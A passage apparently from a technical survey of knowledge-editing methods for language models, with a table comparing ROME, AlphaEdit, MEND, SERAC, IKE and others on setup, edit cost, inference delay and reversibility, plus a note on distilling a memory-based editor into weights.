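| ROME, AlphaEdit | Collect statistics from Wikipedia | About 14 seconds for AlphaEdit | No delay | Restore saved weights |
| KE, MEND | Train an editor for this model | Usually one step | No delay | Restore saved weights |
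| SERAC | Train two networks, reusable across models | Add a line of text | Little delay with the fast classifier | Delete the line |
| IKE | Collect example edits | Choose demonstrations | Hundreds of extra tokens | Leave it out of the prompt |
| SCR | Set up a text retriever | Add a line of text | Roughly double the time | Delete the line |

Mitchell and colleagues suggest keeping a memory from growing without limit by periodically training a copy of the base model to imitate the whole system, memory included, and then emptying the memory. This would cap the storage and speed up the search, but it would also turn removable lines of text into weight changes, which are difficult to undo.
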